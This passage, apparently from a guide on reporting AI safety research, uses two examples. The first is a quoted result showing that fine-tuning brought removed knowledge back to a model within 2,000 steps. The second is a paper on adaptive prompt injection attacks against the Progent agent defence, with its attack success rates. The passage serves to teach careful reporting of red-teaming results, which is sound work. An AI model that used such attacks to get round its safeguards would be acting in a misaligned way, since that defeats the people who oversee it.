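> Our automated researcher and an outside group, both with the weights and full knowledge of the method, fine-tuned the model for up to 500 steps. Neither raised the model's score more than 10 points above that of a model that had not learned the subject. With longer fine-tuning, the knowledge returned within 2,000 steps. Our test caught only 14 of 20 planted flaws, and neither group tried reinforcement learning or retraining in other languages.

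That is long and inelegant, but readers can see from it what to try next. A shorter version belongs in the abstract, because many readers will read no further. It should at least keep the 500-step limit and the failure at 2,000.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a carefully limited null result. It tested Progent, a defence that controls which actions an AI agent may take, on an open-weight model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The paper reports a sample size of three and lists other defences, stronger models and stronger attacks as still to be tested.

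These details also let a reader spot a possible problem that would have been hidden if the paper had said only that Progent "withstands adaptive attacks". An adaptive attacker can always reuse the original attacks, so a competent one should do at least as well as before. The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% may be noise in such a small sample, or the adaptive attack may have been weak.
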